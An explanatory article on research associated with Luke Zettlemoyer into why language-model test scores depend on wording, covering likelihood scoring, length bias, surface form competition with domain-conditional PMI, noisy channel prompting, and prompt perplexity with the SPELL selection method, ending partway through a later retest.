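# Luke Zettlemoyer on why prompting results are fragile: surface form competition and prompt perplexity

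## Background: how a language model is prompted and how its answers are scored

Luke Zettlemoyer is a computer scientist who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to his University of Washington homepage, he is a professor in the university's computer science school and Senior Research Director at Meta. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, lists him as its vice president for 2026. He is also the last author (usually the senior researcher's place) of two papers about how heavily language models' test results depend on wording.

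In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Ari Holtzman, Peter West and colleagues studied the wording of the answers a model chooses from. Holtzman, then Zettlemoyer's doctoral student, and West were equal first authors. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), lead author Hila Gonen and colleagues studied the wording of the question or instruction. They found that accuracy on one news-classification task differed by more than 30 percentage points between hand-written instructions that asked for roughly the same thing.

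Zettlemoyer briefly described the first line of work in the abstract for *Large Language Models*, a talk at Princeton University on 17 November 2022, which promised recent work on prompting that "better controls for surface form variation". The abstract names no papers, but it credits Holtzman and West among the seven people who led the research. It also gives a practical motive. Some models had become "so big we can only afford to do inference", meaning that researchers could run the finished model but could hardly afford to train it further for each new task. They could mainly adjust the prompt and the way they scored the model's answers.

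### Tokens and the probability of a string

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again.

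The same machinery gives the probability of a longer string. In the textbook's example, once "all" has joined the prefix, the probability of "the" is 0.77. The two-token continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prefix x and a continuation y made of the tokens y1 to yn:

P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". The product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes tiny, so in practice researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Log-probabilities are negative, or zero for a certainty, and a value closer to zero means a more probable string.

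The model assigns these probabilities to exact strings, so "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" have separate probabilities. The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others.

### Prompts, and two kinds of model

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It can be a question, an instruction or an unfinished sentence. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify text with an unfinished sentence. They give the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is taken as the model's answer.

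A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a handful of them before the real question. Only the prompt changes, and the model's parameters stay the same. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what the task is and what an answer should look like. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can raise a model's score.

How well a bare question works as a prompt depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They can then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. A base model hasn't had this further training, so a question on its own may not make clear what kind of text should follow. The main experiments in both of Zettlemoyer's papers used base models: OpenAI's GPT-2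 and GPT-3 in 2021, and Meta's OPT and the multilingual model Bloom in 2022.

### Likelihood scoring, step by step

When a language model answers a question in its own words, the answer is hard to grade because a correct answer can take many forms. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a widely used testing program called the Language Model Evaluation Harness, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Software that could reliably detect whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing would solve it, but the best such software is itself a language model, the same kind of system being tested. Multiple choice is the most common way to avoid this problem.

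Likelihood scoring is a way to give a multiple-choice test to a system that only predicts tokens. In one question from COPA, a set of cause-and-effect problems that Holtzman and colleagues used, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the options are "it was crowded." and "it was 3 AM."

The researcher adds each option to the prompt in turn and runs the model over the combined text. For each token of the option, the model gives a probability based on everything before it. The researcher multiplies these probabilities (or adds their logarithms), leaving out those for the prompt's own tokens. The option with the higher score counts as the model's answer, although the model has not written anything. Here GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, which is wrong because bars usually close at a fixed late hour. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top-scoring option is correct.

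Accuracy depends only on whether the correct option ranks first, so it doesn't change if that option moves from a distant second to a close second. Gonen and colleagues therefore also recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, which reflects smaller differences between prompts.

In the bar example, the prompt contains neither option, so the model scores each one without the other in its input. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this layout the cloze formulation and compares it with two others. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. In a hybrid of the two, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the researcher scores the full text of each option.

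The layout can matter more than the choice of model. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on the harder part of ARC, a collection of school science questions, almost all with four options. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the cloze layout and 72.4% with lettered options. The older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, barely above guessing. To benefit from letters, a model has to connect an option's content with its label, which weaker models often fail to do. Qian and colleagues similarly found that cloze gave more informative results for small models, while lettered options became increasingly competitive for larger ones.

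Likelihood scoring also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies that sell access to a model do not expose. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, ranks options by likelihood for models with public weights and has closed models write out an answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, divides models by training instead, using likelihood scoring for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones. So the method no longer produces most of the headline scores of commercial chatbots, but people who build models still use it, for instance to decide which training data to keep.

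### Length bias

Raw probability is a flawed score because it tends to favor short answers. Each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. For example, an option of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, scores 0.01, while an option of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, scores only 0.0016.

| | Two tokens at 0.1 | Four tokens at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
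| Log-probability | −4.61 | −6.44 |
| Log-probability per token | −2.30 | −1.61 |

The short option's raw probability is about six times that of the long option, even though each token of the long option was twice as probable as a token of the short one. Length normalization divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which makes the long option win. The scoring method therefore changes the recorded answer even though the model and the question stay the same.

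Length can be measured in different units. GPT-3's developers divided by the number of tokens in most of their tests. *Multiple choice normalization*, EleutherAI's technical note on the scoring rules in the Evaluation Harness, points out that two models can give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores if they cut text into tokens differently. The Harness therefore divides by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the model.

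Length normalization is a rough correction, and whether it helps depends on the test. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues found that dividing by the number of tokens raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage. On the easier ARC questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%. Oostermeijer (2026) reports in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that the correction often overshoots and favors long answers. His alternative computes each option's probability using an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. Across the benchmarks he tried, it showed less length bias than either raw or length-normalized scoring.

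It is not settled why dividing by length works as well as it does. Holtzman and colleagues offered two guesses, which could both be true. Models may assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so longer answers lose more. Or length may be a proxy for how improbable an answer is without the question. Long answers are usually rare strings, so dividing by length partly makes up for their rarity. The scoring rule that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, domain-conditional PMI, corrects for this improbability directly.

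### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a whole text is to a model. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) )

where log is the natural logarithm and exp undoes it. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their logarithms add up to about −4.16. Dividing by four and flipping the sign gives 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. On average, then, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. If it had predicted every token with certainty, the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value.

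The formula contains the same average that length normalization uses, so picking the answer with the best score per token amounts to picking the one with the lowest perplexity given the question. In the table above, the short option has a perplexity of 10 and the long one a perplexity of 5. Gonen and colleagues computed the perplexity of the prompt instead of the answer, and proposed that prompts with lower perplexity tend to work better.

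### Wording in the answers and wording in the prompt

Wording can therefore distort a test result at two points. The first is the answers that the researcher scores. A model may give most of its probability to the right idea and still get the question wrong, because the test lists that idea in an unusual phrasing while common phrasings take most of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition, and it is the subject of the 2021 paper. The second point is the prompt, which is the subject of the 2022 paper. Two instructions with the same meaning can lead to quite different probabilities for the same set of answers.

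A researcher can address the first problem by changing the scoring formula without changing the prompt, but the second calls for a different prompt.

In an experiment, the effect of the prompt is harder to separate from the effect of the scoring. Holtzman and colleagues concentrated on outputs but repeated one of their tests with fifteen different prompts to check that their result did not depend on a single phrasing. Gonen and colleagues, who focused on prompts, ended every prompt in their classification tasks with a list of the permitted labels, partly because this reduces surface form competition. In tasks where the model had to produce a single word, such as a translation or an antonym, they did not report accuracy, in part because competing phrasings distort it more there. Without such precautions, a fall in accuracy after someone rewords a prompt is hard to interpret, because the new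 prompt may have made the task harder for the model or may only have moved probability from the listed answer to a synonym.

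## 2021: Surface form competition and domain-conditional PMI

Holtzman and colleagues presented surface form competition at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2021. They argued that researchers were underestimating what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do without solved examples, because likelihood scoring measures the probability a model assigns to one exact phrase. Both model families are long obsolete, so the accuracies below don't indicate how well current systems perform.

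### The whirlpool bath

The paper opens with a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", and the correct one is "whirlpool bath". But "bathtub" is a far more common string, so a language model gives it far more probability. "Bathtub" is also a right answer, but the test doesn't list it, so its probability doesn't count toward any option. This can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle", in which case the model gets the question wrong.

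"Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" are two surface forms, or particular strings, for roughly the same concept. Holtzman and colleagues gave a second example, a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the test replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" becomes more probable, even though the two names mean the same thing. Vague replies such as "I don't know" also take probability away from the listed answers.

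This splitting does little harm when a model writes freely, since any of the valid strings will do, but it matters when a researcher treats a string's probability as the model's confidence in an idea. Holtzman's doctoral thesis, *Interpretation Errors* (2023), grouped this problem with other cases in which researchers had misunderstood what they trained models to do. The 2021 paper described the competition in words and examples, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defined it formally and retested it.

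### Deriving the score

The proposed remedy starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. For a question x and an answer y,

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ] = log [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]

The first ratio compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability on its own. A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity tends to cancel. The second ratio follows from Bayes' rule. Since P(x) is the same for every option, ranking the options by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given each answer. The string being scored is then always the question, so it can't lose probability to its synonyms for one answer and not for another.

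The difficulty is P(y). GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to continue documents, and nobody trained them to estimate how often an excerpt occurs with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues found that the models' estimates of P(y) varied wildly, partly because many test answers are extremely rare on the web. They also wanted a narrower quantity, namely how likely a phrase is as an answer to this kind of question. So they put a short generic lead-in, the domain premise, where the plain probability had no context at all:

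PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | domain premise) ]

The domain premise is usually the last few words of the prompt. For "The bar closed because" it is "because", and the denominator measures how likely the option is as a cause of anything. For CommonsenseQA it is "the answer is:", and for a test of story endings it is "The story continues:". The numerator needs no extra lead-in because the full prompt already makes the type of task clear. A researcher scores each option after the full prompt and again after the domain premise, then subtracts the second log-probability from the first. The method needs no training or labeled data, but someone has to write the domain premise.

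The numbers in this example are invented:

| Option | Probability after the question | Probability after the domain premise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "puddle" | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 |
| "whirlpool bath" | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 |

Raw scoring picks "puddle", because 0.010 is more than 0.004. PMI_DC picks "whirlpool bath", because the question made that phrase 40 times as likely and "puddle" only twice as likely. (Taking the logarithm of the ratios doesn't change their order.)

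This works without a list of synonyms because the split among them cancels exactly if the phrase keeps the same share of its concept's probability in both contexts. Suppose "whirlpool bath" always gets 1% of the probability that the model gives to baths under any name. The invented figures then imply that baths as a whole have a probability of 0.40 after the question and 0.01 after the domain premise, a ratio that is also 40. The assumption of a constant share can fail, for instance when a formally worded question makes formal synonyms more likely.

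Even when the assumption holds, PMI_DC changes how the answer is chosen. It selects the answer whose probability the question raises by the largest factor, which isn't always the answer the model gives the highest probability. For example, an answer that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a ratio of 3, so it loses to one that rises from 0.001 to 0.01, a ratio of 10. A gain in accuracy may therefore come from this change in selection, with or without competition among synonyms.

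### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion. They used 16 splits of 13 datasets, covering story completion, school science, reading comprehension and text classification. They compared domain-conditional PMI with other scores, including raw probability and length normalization. As a control, they also ranked the options by their probability given only the domain premise, without the question.

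These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, in percent. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions.

| Dataset | Domain premise alone | Raw | Length-normalized | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

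According to the paper's summary, PMI_DC won or tied on 62.5% of the datasets at this size, which would be 10 of 16, but the full results show 11. No other scoring method was best on more than three, and PMI_DC also came first on most datasets at every smaller size.

The 58.0% on OpenBookQA was only slightly above the 57.6% that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had already reported. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3's developers had used a similar ratio, with "A:" as the lead-in, on three of their more than 20 datasets, but the developers hadn't compared it with their standard score. The 2021 paper added a systematic comparison, lead-ins written for each task, and an explanation of why such a ratio might help.

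PMI_DC lost clearly on HellaSwag and ARC Easy, and the paper explains each result separately. GPT-2 wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, which tend to be on topic but strange in themselves. A reader can often reject them without looking at the passage, and dividing by an ending's probability out of context removes that clue. In ARC Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air" to explain how clouds form, and PMI_DC discounts the familiar phrasing that raw probability favors.

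Holtzman and colleagues reached both explanations by inspecting the datasets after seeing the results, and they didn't test either one separately. But the control column, which uses the domain premise alone, is consistent with both. On HellaSwag the control gets 43.5%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the right ending is often the more natural string even without its passage. On OpenBookQA it gets only 10.6%, again compared with 25% for guessing, so the right answers tend to be the less common strings. That gives an advantage to any score that discounts common strings, and part of PMI_DC's largest gain may therefore reflect how people wrote the wrong options.

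BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, was the third dataset where PMI_DC did not consistently score highest. For several model sizes, the control did. It gives the same answer to every question and is right 62.2% of the time when that answer is the majority one. PMI_DC reached 64.0% with the largest GPT-3. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that the questions needed more reasoning than these models could do.

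### Contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had proposed the closest competing method a few months earlier, mainly for few-shot prompts. It showed that such prompts were so unstable that reordering one set of four solved examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on SST-2, a test that asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

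Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases in GPT-3, toward labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. To measure the combined effect, they replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Contextual calibration corrects for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability with the content-free input. If a real review scored 0.60 positive and 0.40 negative (invented numbers), the corrected scores would be about 0.97 and 1.05, and the answer would change to negative.

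Both methods divide an answer's probability by the probability the model would give it without the question. Contextual calibration keeps the rest of the prompt in the denominator, including any solved examples, and can correct for all three biases. PMI_DC keeps only the short lead-in and corrects for common words, but it suits tests whose options change from question to question, which have no fixed set of labels to calibrate.

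Holtzman and colleagues compared PMI_DC with calibration on five datasets. With the largest GPT-3, PMI_DC scored higher on four and lower on SST-2 (71.4% against 75.8%). However, they took the calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues, who used different prompts. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, raw scoring gave 43.9% with Zhao's setup and 75.4% with Holtzman's. After correction, calibration scored 73.9% and PMI_DC 74.7%. Because the raw scores were so far apart, that 0.8-point gap can't show which formula is better.

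Researchers who design tests for base models still treat PMI as one of several scoring options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, compared it with length-based scores, and Qian and colleagues did the same in October 2026.

### COPA Flipped

Higher accuracy makes PMI_DC a useful score, but it doesn't establish that surface form competition caused raw scoring's lower accuracy. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues built a version of COPA in which the competition could not occur.

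An ordinary COPA question, like the one about the bar, has one beginning and two possible endings. COPA Flipped swaps cause and effect and changes "because" to "so". Each question then has two possible beginnings, such as "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and one ending, "the bar closed". The model's answer is whichever beginning makes that ending more probable. Since both options are scored on the same ending, unusual wording can't lower the score of just one of them.

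On the flipped questions, raw scoring, length normalization and PMI_DC had identical accuracy at every model size. They had to tie because both options have the same ending. Length normalization divides both scores by the same length, and PMI_DC divides both probabilities by the same number, so neither can change which option comes first. Holtzman and colleagues cited the tie as evidence that the other scores work as well as PMI_DC once the competition is gone, but the three scores would tie even if surface form competition had never affected any COPA question.

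Comparing raw scoring before and after the flip is more informative. If competition had been doing the damage, removing it should raise accuracy.

| Model | Raw, original COPA | Raw, COPA Flipped | PMI_DC, original COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 125M | 61.0 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 350M | 67.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-2 760M | 69.8 | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 1.6B | 69.0 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 68.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
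| GPT-3 6.7B | 75.8 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3 13B | 79.2 | 79.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 85.2 | 83.6 | 89.2 |

Flipping raises raw accuracy for four models, leaves it unchanged for one and lowers it for three, and the changes are mostly small. The experiment used the development set, which has 500 questions according to Gordon in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, so one question is worth 0.2 points and the largest model's drop amounts to eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, flipping adds about 0.7 points to raw scoring, while PMI_DC adds 2.9 on the original questions. The two largest models gain 5.0 and 4.0 points from PMI_DC but do not gain from flipping.

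This is weak support for the claim that competition was the main cause, but it doesn't refute the claim, because flipping also makes the sentences less natural. "So" and "because" are not perfect opposites, and Holtzman and colleagues used this to explain why PMI_DC did better on the original questions than on the flipped ones. The same awkwardness could have hidden a benefit to raw scoring, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing competition from the effect of less natural wording.

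In one example from the paper, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 after "The bar closed because", and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. With natural logarithms, a difference of 4 means that the first phrase was roughly 55 times as probable, although both are sensible reasons for a bar to close. In the flipped version, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either time. The example shows that raw probability can differ greatly between two answers that are about equally good. However, the two phrases aren't exact synonyms, and one hand-picked case can't show how often such gaps change an answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) later measured how splitting among wrong answers can distort accuracy in a controlled training experiment.

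### Fifteen prompts for one task

The paper has one direct test of whether PMI_DC also makes a model less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues ran SST-2 with the fifteen prompt templates that Zhao and colleagues had written. Some just use the labels "Review:" and "Answer:", some put the review inside a sentence about what critics thought, and one imitates an encyclopedia article.

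PMI_DC had higher average accuracy than raw scoring at all eight model sizes, but the spread across templates grew at seven of them. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the mean rose from 56.1% to 66.2%, and the standard deviation rose from 9.0 to 15.7 points. The spread shrank only for the largest model, from 15.7 to 14.0 points.

The spread can widen without PMI_DC making the models more fragile. With two labels, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and raw scoring left most of the models not far above that. When many templates score near chance, their accuracies are close together, so a better scoring method that improves only some of them widens the spread. Still, the result rules out the simple explanation that prompt sensitivity is mostly competition among answer wordings. The templates use different labels, including "positive" and "negative", "good" and "bad", and "5" and "0". Correcting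 for how common each label is should have helped to even out those differences, yet a large spread remained. Holtzman and colleagues claimed only that PMI_DC kept its lead across prompts.

The results were better, though uneven, when the prompt included four solved examples. Across five random sets of examples, PMI_DC reduced the spread on SST-2 at five model sizes and increased it at three. It raised the mean for the largest GPT-3 from 89.9% to 95.5% and cut the standard deviation from 5.5 points to 0.7, but it lowered the mean for the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 92.9% to 79.8% and more than tripled the spread. Zhao and colleagues, who also put solved examples in the prompt, reported that contextual calibration reduced the variance across the same fifteen templates.

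### Scoring the input instead of the label

Zettlemoyer was also the last author of *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which turned the reversal behind COPA Flipped into a general method for classifying text. The idea came from communication theory and machine translation, where a "noisy channel" model works backward from a received message to its likely source. An ordinary classifier, which the paper calls a direct model, estimates the probability of "It was great" after the review "A three-hour cinema master class". The channel model estimates the probability of the review after "It was great" and then after "It was terrible".

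By Bayes' rule, P(label | input) is proportional to P(input | label) × P(label). Min and colleagues assumed that all labels were equally likely beforehand, so they only needed to compute P(input | label). If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, this would rank the labels the same way as plain PMI. Real models estimate P(input | label) and P(label | input) separately, so the rankings can differ. Min and colleagues thought the channel model might have more to learn from when examples are scarce, because it has to account for every word of the input.

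They tested GPT-2 Large on eleven datasets with 16 solved examples, running each test 20 times, once for each combination of four label phrasings and five random draws of examples. The best channel variant averaged 58.9%, and its worst runs averaged 50.8%. The best direct variant, which included a correction like PMI_DC, averaged 55.8%, and its worst runs averaged 43.6%. On SST-2, with all the examples in one prompt, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for the channel model, 8.2 for the corrected direct model and 9.4 for the uncorrected one.

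The channel model's advantage was mainly in reliability, since the corrected direct model had the highest best-case accuracy on most datasets. But the channel model was not always more reliable. When Min and colleagues gave the model one SST-2 example at a time and combined the results, the channel model had the larger spread, 7.9 points against 5.8.

These runs varied both the examples and the label phrasing, so the lower variance doesn't show the effect of wording alone. The zero-shot runs isolate that effect because they varied only the phrasing. In those runs, the channel model averaged 52.0%, with a worst case of 47.0%, and the corrected direct model averaged 50.5%, with a worst case of 43.6%. Most of the improvement therefore appeared only when the prompt contained solved examples.

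## 2022: Prompt perplexity as a predictor of performance

Gonen and colleagues began with four instructions for AG News, a test in which models sort news stories by topic. Each instruction followed a news story and came with the same list of possible topics.

| Prompt | Accuracy of OPT 175B (%) |
|---|---|
| "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" | 71.2 |
| "What is the best way to describe this article?" | 68.2 |
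| "What is this article about?" | 52.4 |
| "What is this piece of news regarding?" | 40.9 |

It is hard to guess from the wording which of several prompts will work best, even when most people would treat them as the same request. Gonen and colleagues proposed that, among reasonable prompts for a task, a model performs better with those that have lower perplexity, meaning the model assigns their text a higher probability. "Reasonable" here means fluent English that describes the task. The hypothesis doesn't cover arbitrary strings of tokens or common phrases unrelated to the task.

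### Why perplexity stands in for frequency

The hypothesis is based on the idea that a model may be better at a task if the phrase describing it, or something close to it, occurs often in the model's training data. The obvious way to check is to count how often each prompt occurs there. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's training data for all 108 of their AG News prompts but found only 9 verbatim, too few to relate frequency to accuracy. An exact search also misses close variants, and the training data for models such as GPT-3 isn't public.

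Computing perplexity requires only the model, and perplexity should also reflect close variants of a prompt. But with so few matches, Gonen and colleagues couldn't check whether their low-perplexity prompts were the more frequent ones, so that part of their argument remains untested.

They scored each prompt by combining it with each of 1,000 inputs from the task (news stories, for AG News) and averaging the perplexity of the combined texts. These texts left out the correct labels, so the calculation needs no labeled data. They included the inputs to tie each prompt to its task, because otherwise they would have been testing whether some phrases work better on every task.

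In the classification tasks, the input came before the instruction, so the instruction did not affect the probabilities of the input's tokens. Differences in perplexity between two prompts for the same input therefore came only from the wording and length of the instruction. Length alone correlated weakly with performance, and the correlations were almost never significant.

### From four prompts to a hundred

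Four prompts are too few for a correlation, so Gonen and colleagues expanded each set in two steps. They started with 4 to 13 hand-written prompts per task and asked GPT-3 to paraphrase them, using seven differently worded requests. They then translated the results into other languages and back into English. The AG News set grew from 4 prompts to 23 after paraphrasing and 108 after translation, and the final sets for all tasks ranged from 94 to 178. They used GPT-3 for the paraphrasing because it wasn't one of the models they were testing.

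They tested OPT with 1.3, 30 and 175 billion parameters and Bloom with 176 billion on seven classification tasks, an antonym task and a task of translating single words from English. The prompts contained no solved examples. They scored each prompt by the correct label's log-probability and, in classification, also by accuracy.

### Strong correlations on some tasks only

These are the Pearson correlations between perplexity and accuracy for the two largest models. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and the hypothesis predicts negative values, meaning that accuracy falls as perplexity rises. An asterisk marks correlations that pass a significance threshold, which Gonen and colleagues made stricter to account for the number of tests.

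| Dataset | What the model classifies | OPT 175B | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news story | −0.77* | −0.44* |
| DBpedia | Topic of a text | −0.51* | −0.35* |
| Newspop | Topic of a news item | −0.20 | −0.59* |
| Emotion | Emotion in a text | −0.30* | −0.48* |
| GLUE Cola | Whether a sentence is grammatical | −0.04 | −0.25* |
| Tweet Offensive | Whether a tweet is offensive | 0.18 | −0.20 |
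| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Three of seven tasks pass for OPT and five of seven for Bloom. The correlations vary as much in size as in sign. A correlation of −0.77 means that perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variation in accuracy between prompts, while −0.30 means about 9%. On Emotion, OPT 175B averaged only 16.4% accuracy, about what guessing among six emotions would give.

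For OPT 175B, perplexity also correlated negatively with the log-probability of the correct label on AG News (−0.63) and DBpedia (−0.50). On IMDB the correlation was significant in the opposite direction (0.35), meaning that higher-perplexity prompts tended to give the correct label more probability. Smaller models mostly showed weaker effects. For OPT 30B, the correlation with accuracy was significant only on AG News.

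Word translation looks far more consistent. With OPT 175B, the Pearson correlation between perplexity and label score was between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine target languages. But the prompts were identical except for the name of the language, so these aren't nine independent confirmations. On average, any two languages shared 8.6 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts.

Quotation marks also explain part of the effect. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks (*The word for "dog" in French is "*) had both lower perplexity and better scores than those that didn't. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlations shrank to between −0.28 and −0.38, though they remained significant for almost all languages. The correlations were weaker still among prompts without quotation marks. An opening quotation mark at the end of a prompt makes a single word likely to come next, so it could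 help the model for reasons unrelated to how familiar the phrase is.

### SPELL

Gonen and colleagues turned the finding into a method for choosing prompts, which they named SPELL (Selecting Prompts by Estimating LM Likelihood):

1. Write a few prompts for the task by hand.
2. Expand the set with machine paraphrases and back-translation.
3. Compute each prompt's perplexity, averaged over a sample of task inputs.
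4. Keep the few prompts with the lowest perplexity, for example three.

They compared the three selected prompts with the hand-written ones and reported average gains of 1.8 points for OPT 175B and 2.3 for Bloom. Their results also allow a comparison with the whole expanded set. Averaged over the seven tasks, the accuracies in percent are:

| Model | All prompts | Hand-written prompts | Three lowest-perplexity prompts |
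|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 53.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| Bloom | 53.2 | 56.6 | 58.9 |

Perplexity was a fairly useful filter, since the selected prompts beat the average of the full set by 5 to 6 points. Most of that gain offset the lower scores of the paraphrases, which tended to do worse than the prompts people had written.

The gains over hand-written prompts were also uneven. Each model gained about 10 points on Newspop, and without that task OPT's average gain falls to about 0.4. OPT lost accuracy on three of the seven tasks. Bloom lost accuracy only on AG News, where it fell 12.5 points, from 63.5% to 51.0%. Bloom's correlation on AG News was a respectable −0.44, yet its three lowest-perplexity prompts did barely better than the 50.3% average of all 108. A correlation across all the prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the few with the lowest perplexity are good.

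Gonen and colleagues also claimed that SPELL gave more consistent results. For OPT, the standard deviation among the three selected prompts averaged 5.07 points, compared with 6.86 among the hand-written ones. For Bloom, it averaged 2.6, compared with 7.47. But most hand-written sets had more than three prompts. When Gonen and colleagues selected as many low-perplexity prompts as there were hand-written ones, the averages rose to 6.32 for OPT and 3.78 for Bloom, so the improvement for OPT nearly disappeared.

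### Correlation and cause

None of this establishes that familiarity makes a prompt work. A paraphrase changes many things at once, and any of them could affect both perplexity and accuracy. In the AG News example, the two best prompts are worded as requests for the "best way to describe" the article and the "most accurate label", which lead naturally into a list of topics to choose from, while the two worst are worded as open questions. The better prompts may work because they fit the format of the task, and a question that fits could also be more predictable.

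Gonen and colleagues ruled out one confounder. Garbled paraphrases would have high perplexity and work badly, which alone could create the correlation between perplexity and performance. Gonen's team had other researchers remove unreasonable prompts from two tasks, and the correlations stayed significant. On AG News with OPT 175B, the Pearson correlation between perplexity and label score went from −0.63 to −0.62.

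Gonen and colleagues worked with already trained models, so they could only observe which prompts went with which scores. Testing the causal claim directly would require training copies of a model on data that differ only in how often a given phrase appears.

### Retesting with controlled grammar

The most direct challenge came from Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, in parallel sets that differ in one linguistic feature at a time. For example, "Do you find this movie review positive?" becomes "Did you find…", "Might you find…" or "Do you find this movie appraisal positive?" They tested the prompts on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and whether one statement follows from another. They used five models, three of them base models (OPT 1.3B, OPT 30B and LLaMA 30B) and two of them instruction-tuned versions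 of OPT. Like Gonen and colleagues, they changed only the instruction and averaged perplexity over many inputs, in their case 500.

Five models and six datasets give 30 Spearman rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy. Of these, 6 were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 9 were significantly positive and 15 were not significant. The sign could differ even within one model family. On CommitmentBank, one of the two inference datasets, the correlation was 0.43 for OPT 1.3B and −0.59 for OPT 30B.

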